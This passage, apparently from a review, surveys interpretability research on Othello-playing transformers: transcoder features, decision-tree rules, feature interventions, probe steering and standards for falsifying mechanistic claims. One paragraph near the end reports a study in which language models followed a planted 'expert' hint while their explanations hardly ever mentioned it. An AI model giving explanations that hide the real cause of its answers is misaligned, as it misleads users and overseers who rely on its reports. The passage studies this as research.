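Zhang fitted trees to learned features rather than to the neurons themselves. A network can represent more properties than it has neurons, in which case each neuron responds to several unrelated things. To separate these, Zhang trained a transcoder for each layer, which replaces the MLP block with up to 8,192 features, each with its own learned threshold. Zhang also trained sparse autoencoders to do the same for the residual stream. The training penalised the number of active features and rewarded correct next-move predictions.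 With any one of these models in place, accuracy stayed within 0.33 percentage points of the original.

The trees could use about 700 yes/no descriptors, which covered the state of each square, the latest flips and their directions, up to six previous moves, the stage of the game, and the number of discs and legal moves. Trees could be up to ten questions deep, and Zhang kept the shallowest one with an F1 of at least 0.99, or the best one if none did.

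Zhang also looked for the smallest set of transcoder features that each layer needs by removing the least active features until the network could no longer keep an accuracy of about 99.5%. The last column of the table gives the number of well-described features in that set.

| Layer | Features with a tree | F1 above 0.99 | Size of the smallest set | Well-described features in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
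| 0 | 258 | 150 (58.1%) | 291 | 150 |
| 1 | 444 | 74 (16.7%) | 205 | 38 |
| 2 | 647 | 67 (10.4%) | 743 | 67 |
| 3 | 896 | 44 (4.9%) | 301 | 23 |
| 4 | 542 | 22 (4.1%) | 265 | 10 |
| 5 | 2,938 | 53 (1.8%) | 800 | 2 |

In layer 5, 51 of the 53 well-described features can be removed with almost no loss of accuracy, so a near-perfect fit is weak evidence that the network needs a feature there. The order of removal somewhat exaggerates how dispensable these features are. A feature that is active at one position in 10,000 hardly affects average accuracy, but it may be essential at that position.

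The 58.1% for layer 0 also applies to a small group. Across all six layers, 410 of 5,725 transcoder features, or 7.2%, have an F1 above 0.99. Among sparse autoencoder features, that share falls from 35.8% in layer 0 to 6.8% in layer 5.

These F1 scores may be inflated, because Zhang sampled equal numbers of positions where a feature was on and off. A layer 0 feature is on at about 2.5% of positions on average. A tree that finds 99% of those positions and wrongly predicts "on" at 1% of the others has an F1 of 0.99 on a balanced sample. At the natural rate, its F1 drops to 0.83 because over a quarter of its positive predictions are false alarms.

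Zhang attributes the lower scores in the work of Singh and colleagues, which the thesis puts at an R-squared of about 0.8, largely to neurons that mix several properties. That may be part of the reason, but the comparison can't establish it because the two projects also differ in board size, metric, tree depth, descriptors and sampling. Their results also differ on where the readable neurons are. On the full board, the best-fitted neurons are in layers 5 and 6 of eight.

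### Missing descriptors

To find out why single decision trees fit some features poorly, Zhang compared them with random forests, which combine the votes of 100 trees and can represent much more complicated rules. Both methods scored above 0.9 for 70.9% of the transcoder features. Only the forest scored above 0.9 for another 13.3%, which suggests that those features follow rules too complicated for one tree. Neither method scored above 0.9 for 13.1% of the transcoder features and 20.0% of the sparse autoencoder features. Zhang concludes that these features respond to something the 700 descriptors don't capture.

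That reading is plausible, though a forest can also fail because it has too few examples or because a feature follows no rule. If it is right, the problem should be worse for the neurons on the full board, whose trees had fewer properties to choose from. One of Zhang's layer 1 features fires near the end of the game, and the tree fitted to it gives the rule "at least 28 discs AND fewer than three legal moves", with an F1 of 0.959. The 320 properties used for the full board include neither the number of discs nor the number of legal moves.

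Extra descriptors also create a problem when two of them are equivalent. Several of Zhang's features have rules such as "nobody has played on square 19". Since a filled square stays filled, this is true exactly when square 19 is empty, so no game could distinguish the two descriptions. Whether we call such a feature a record of past moves or a fact about the board depends on which descriptor the tree happened to select.

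### Six interventions in one game

Zhang then changed individual features while the network processed a 32-move game. Squares are numbered 0 to 35, and the percentages are probabilities for the next move.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 transcoder: swap "the latest move is 32" and "the latest move is 18" | Moves legal only after 32 fall from 12.7% to 0.2%; the move legal only after 18 rises from 0.05% to 14.1% |
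| Layer 4 transcoder: zero nine features for an opposing disc on square 8 | A move legal only without that disc rises from 0.02% to 7.37% |
| Layer 0 transcoder: zero "nobody has played on 19" | Square 19 falls from 40.5% to 21.4% |
| Layer 1 transcoder: zero a feature that mixes history, board and flips | Legal moves rise from 75.1% to 91.4% |
| Layer 2 autoencoder: zero "nobody has played on 16" | Square 16 loses over 90% of its probability at all 14 steps where it is legal |
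| Layer 4 autoencoder: zero ten features for an opposing disc on square 20 | Moves legal only without that disc rise from 20.0% to 34.1% |

The swap in layer 0 is the most convincing of these. It moves probability from one specific set of moves to another, as the rules for the two features predict. A general disturbance would be unlikely to do that, so the swap is good evidence that the network uses these features.

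The edit to square 8 had a weaker effect. The probability of moves that are legal only with the opposing disc in place fell from 25.7% to 21.8%, so the network still behaves largely as if the disc were there. The same edit in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. Zhang suggests that later layers may restore the information, or that those layers may hold other features that carry it. The edit zeroed nine features, whereas the control zeroed one unrelated feature, so the two were not equally disruptive.

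Zeroing the mixed feature in layer 1 improved the predictions. Its tree has an F1 of 0.991, but at this position the feature was helping to produce an illegal move. A rule can therefore describe very accurately when a feature fires even if the feature isn't useful every time.

Some of the figures need checking. For the edit to square 19, the thesis gives 21.4% in the text but 8.5% in its summary table. The lower figure may come from a version that zeroed the feature at every step. In the last experiment, moves that are illegal on the real board start with a combined probability of 20.0%, which is surprisingly high for such an accurate network. All six experiments use the same game, so we can't estimate how much the effects vary. Zhang presents them as case studies because each intervention has to be checked for one feature at one point in one game.

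### Probes that differ but steer alike

*MetaOthello*, another 2026 project, distinguishes how similar two directions are from whether they have the same effect. Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained transformers on mixtures of two rule sets, with 20 million games of each. One mixture combined ordinary Othello with NoMidFlip, in which only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line flip. Another combined it with DelFlank, in which enclosed discs disappear and a player may move next to any disc of their own colour.

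The researchers trained separate board-state probes on the positions from each game. The matching directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 for Othello and NoMidFlip, but only about 0.67, an angle of 48 degrees, for Othello and DelFlank. They then edited the board in one game with the probe from the other, adding five times the probe's direction at all eight layers. In both pairs, the other game's probe steered the predictions nearly as well as the game's own.

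Simple geometry offers one explanation for the DelFlank result. If *w* is the right direction and *w′* the wrong one, both of length 1, then

$$5w' = 5\,(0.67\,w + 0.74\,u) = 3.35\,w + 3.7\,u$$

where *u* is perpendicular to *w*. If later layers ignore *u*, the edit works like one of size 3.35 along the right direction. That may be plenty, especially when researchers repeat it at every layer. Alternatively, the network may respond to both directions. Smaller edits, or edits along *u* alone, would help to tell these cases apart. The researchers also trained each network only once, so the result could differ in another training run.

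Either way, this weakens the link between the probe comparison and the interventions on Othello-GPT. Probe agreement depends on the exact angle between a neuron's weights and a probe's direction. Suppose a neuron has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with one probe's direction, and that direction has a similarity of 0.67 with a second probe's. The neuron's similarity with the second direction could in principle be anything from −0.41 to 0.95. The two probes could steer the network equally well and still assign the neuron different reference sets. Successful steering therefore supports the claim that the network uses the board state, but it does not show that a probe is precise enough to determine which squares a single neuron reads.

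*MetaOthello* also includes a case where an average hides a mechanism. Many openings are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The researchers found that the network tells the games apart using a path through the fourth layer's MLP block, one attention head in the fifth layer, and the fifth layer's MLP block. Ablating this path reduced the total probability on valid moves only from 0.999 to 0.964, but raised the probability on moves valid only in the wrong game from 0.0001 to 0.0115, over a hundredfold. A test that scored only valid moves would therefore have made the path look unimportant. Steering the path shifted the network towards either game, while steering the next most important head in the fifth layer had no effect.

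### Can interventions single out one explanation?

None of the checks so far rules out the possibility that a different mechanism produces the same activation. Researchers usually try to rule this out by intervening on intermediate values. They propose an algorithm, match each of its variables to some part of the network, and change the variable and its matching part together. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these changes after which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

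More than one algorithm can get a perfect score. Méloux and colleagues found that two different algorithms fitted a small XOR network perfectly. They count two explanations as incompatible only if both address the same behaviour at the same level of detail. "The neuron detects a legal diagonal" and "the neuron fires when C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" are therefore compatible, because the second spells out the first. But "the neuron combines the three conditions" and "an earlier layer combines them" are incompatible.

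The problem gets worse if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. They match the two with an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables.

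One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, so a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table, computing the value the algorithm's variable should have and placing it in the chosen coordinate. Another assumption is that the layer's activations can lead to every possible output. After a researcher changes the coordinate, the reverse map can therefore pick activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires, so the map does the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

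Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on language models with random weights. The task was to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence, which an untrained model cannot do. With non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy still reached 100%. Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem but assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. The researchers see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

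This objection applies less to the Othello results than to most. A linear map has the same form as the weighted sum that a neuron computes first, and Nanda and colleagues fitted their probes to the board, not to the outcome of interventions. Their probes also did far worse on a network with random weights, a control that the non-linear maps fail. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, so a map's simplicity may itself be evidence. These results still don't make a linear explanation unique, because a linear direction can be the wrong one.

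Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it allows prediction or control. They also discuss requiring an explanation to meet several complementary criteria, which is closest to what Singh and colleagues did. How much this helps depends on whether each criterion rules out explanations that the others allow.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026) respond by changing how models are built. Their company, Guide Labs, trained an eight-billion-parameter language model whose final step passes through a layer of labelled concepts, so each output score is an exact sum of contributions. By the company's own figures, its benchmark results are within about 10% of the average for similar models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. The exact sum covers only the step from the concept layer to the output,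 so it is as hard as before to establish how the rest of the network arrives at the concepts.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) measures the distance, in terms of information, between a network's mechanism and the nearest mechanism that would make a claim about it false. When this distance is short, researchers need many experiments to confirm the claim. They can often estimate the distance from a small pilot before running the full study.

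The same reasoning applies to two rival rules for an Othello neuron. If they disagree at 1% of positions, a random sample of 298 positions has a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement. If they disagree at 0.01%, the same chance requires almost 30,000 positions. If they never disagree in legal games, only an intervention can distinguish them.

### Stating what would falsify a rule

In September 2026, Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposed a standard for claims that a model uses a particular piece of information. Every favourable result needs a matched control, produced by the same procedure but with the identity of the information removed. Only the difference between the two counts as evidence:

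$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Δ is the measured effect, *I*_C the intervention on the information and *I*₀ the control.

The proposal comes from a study of whether language models draw on the real cause of their answers when explaining them. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions claiming that an expert chose a particular wrong option. The sentence made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to pick that option, although their explanations hardly ever mentioned the expert. In one model, a direction in the activations predicted which option the sentence named with an R-squared of 0.95, and editing along it had a larger effect than editing along a random direction with matching geometry. Although these results would normally pass as good evidence, a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

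This control would be easy to apply to Othello-GPT. Researchers could train a probe for D1 on labels taken from a different game at the same move number. The labels would keep the right frequencies for each stage of play but carry no information about the actual board. Edits along this probe should have much less effect than edits of equal size along the real one. For the pattern ablations, researchers could shuffle the rules among neurons that fire about equally often, then zero the neurons newly matched to the diagonal pattern. If C0 fell nearly as far as before, the match between rules and neurons would not explain the effect. Eftekharizadeh also measures how much each edit changes the activations, because directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes.

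Other proposals concern how to report such claims. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) argues for shared guidelines that would require every claim to come with the same kinds of measurements and with tests on unfamiliar inputs. Claims that researchers could not test this way would be labeled "largely uncertain". *Position* (2026) recommends that researchers list the assumptions behind a mechanistic explanation and all the mechanisms that remain compatible with the data.

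A neuron's rule could be split into claims that can fail separately. The claim that Nanda's neuron fires only when C0 is empty, D1 is "theirs" and E2 is "mine" has held up well, but the neuron is known not to fire every time this pattern is present. Its output weights are consistent with the claim that it promotes C0. The claim that it reads the owner of D1 directly from the residual stream would be false if changing D1 just before the neuron's layer left the activation unchanged. A single score for the rule combines these claims, although the evidence for each is very different.

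Under Eftekharizadeh's standard, passing a control is necessary but not sufficient to establish a claim, and failing one means only that the claim is "not established". The standard also requires researchers to choose the layer, the size of the edit and the measure of success before seeing the results, because someone who keeps trying new combinations will eventually find one that passes.
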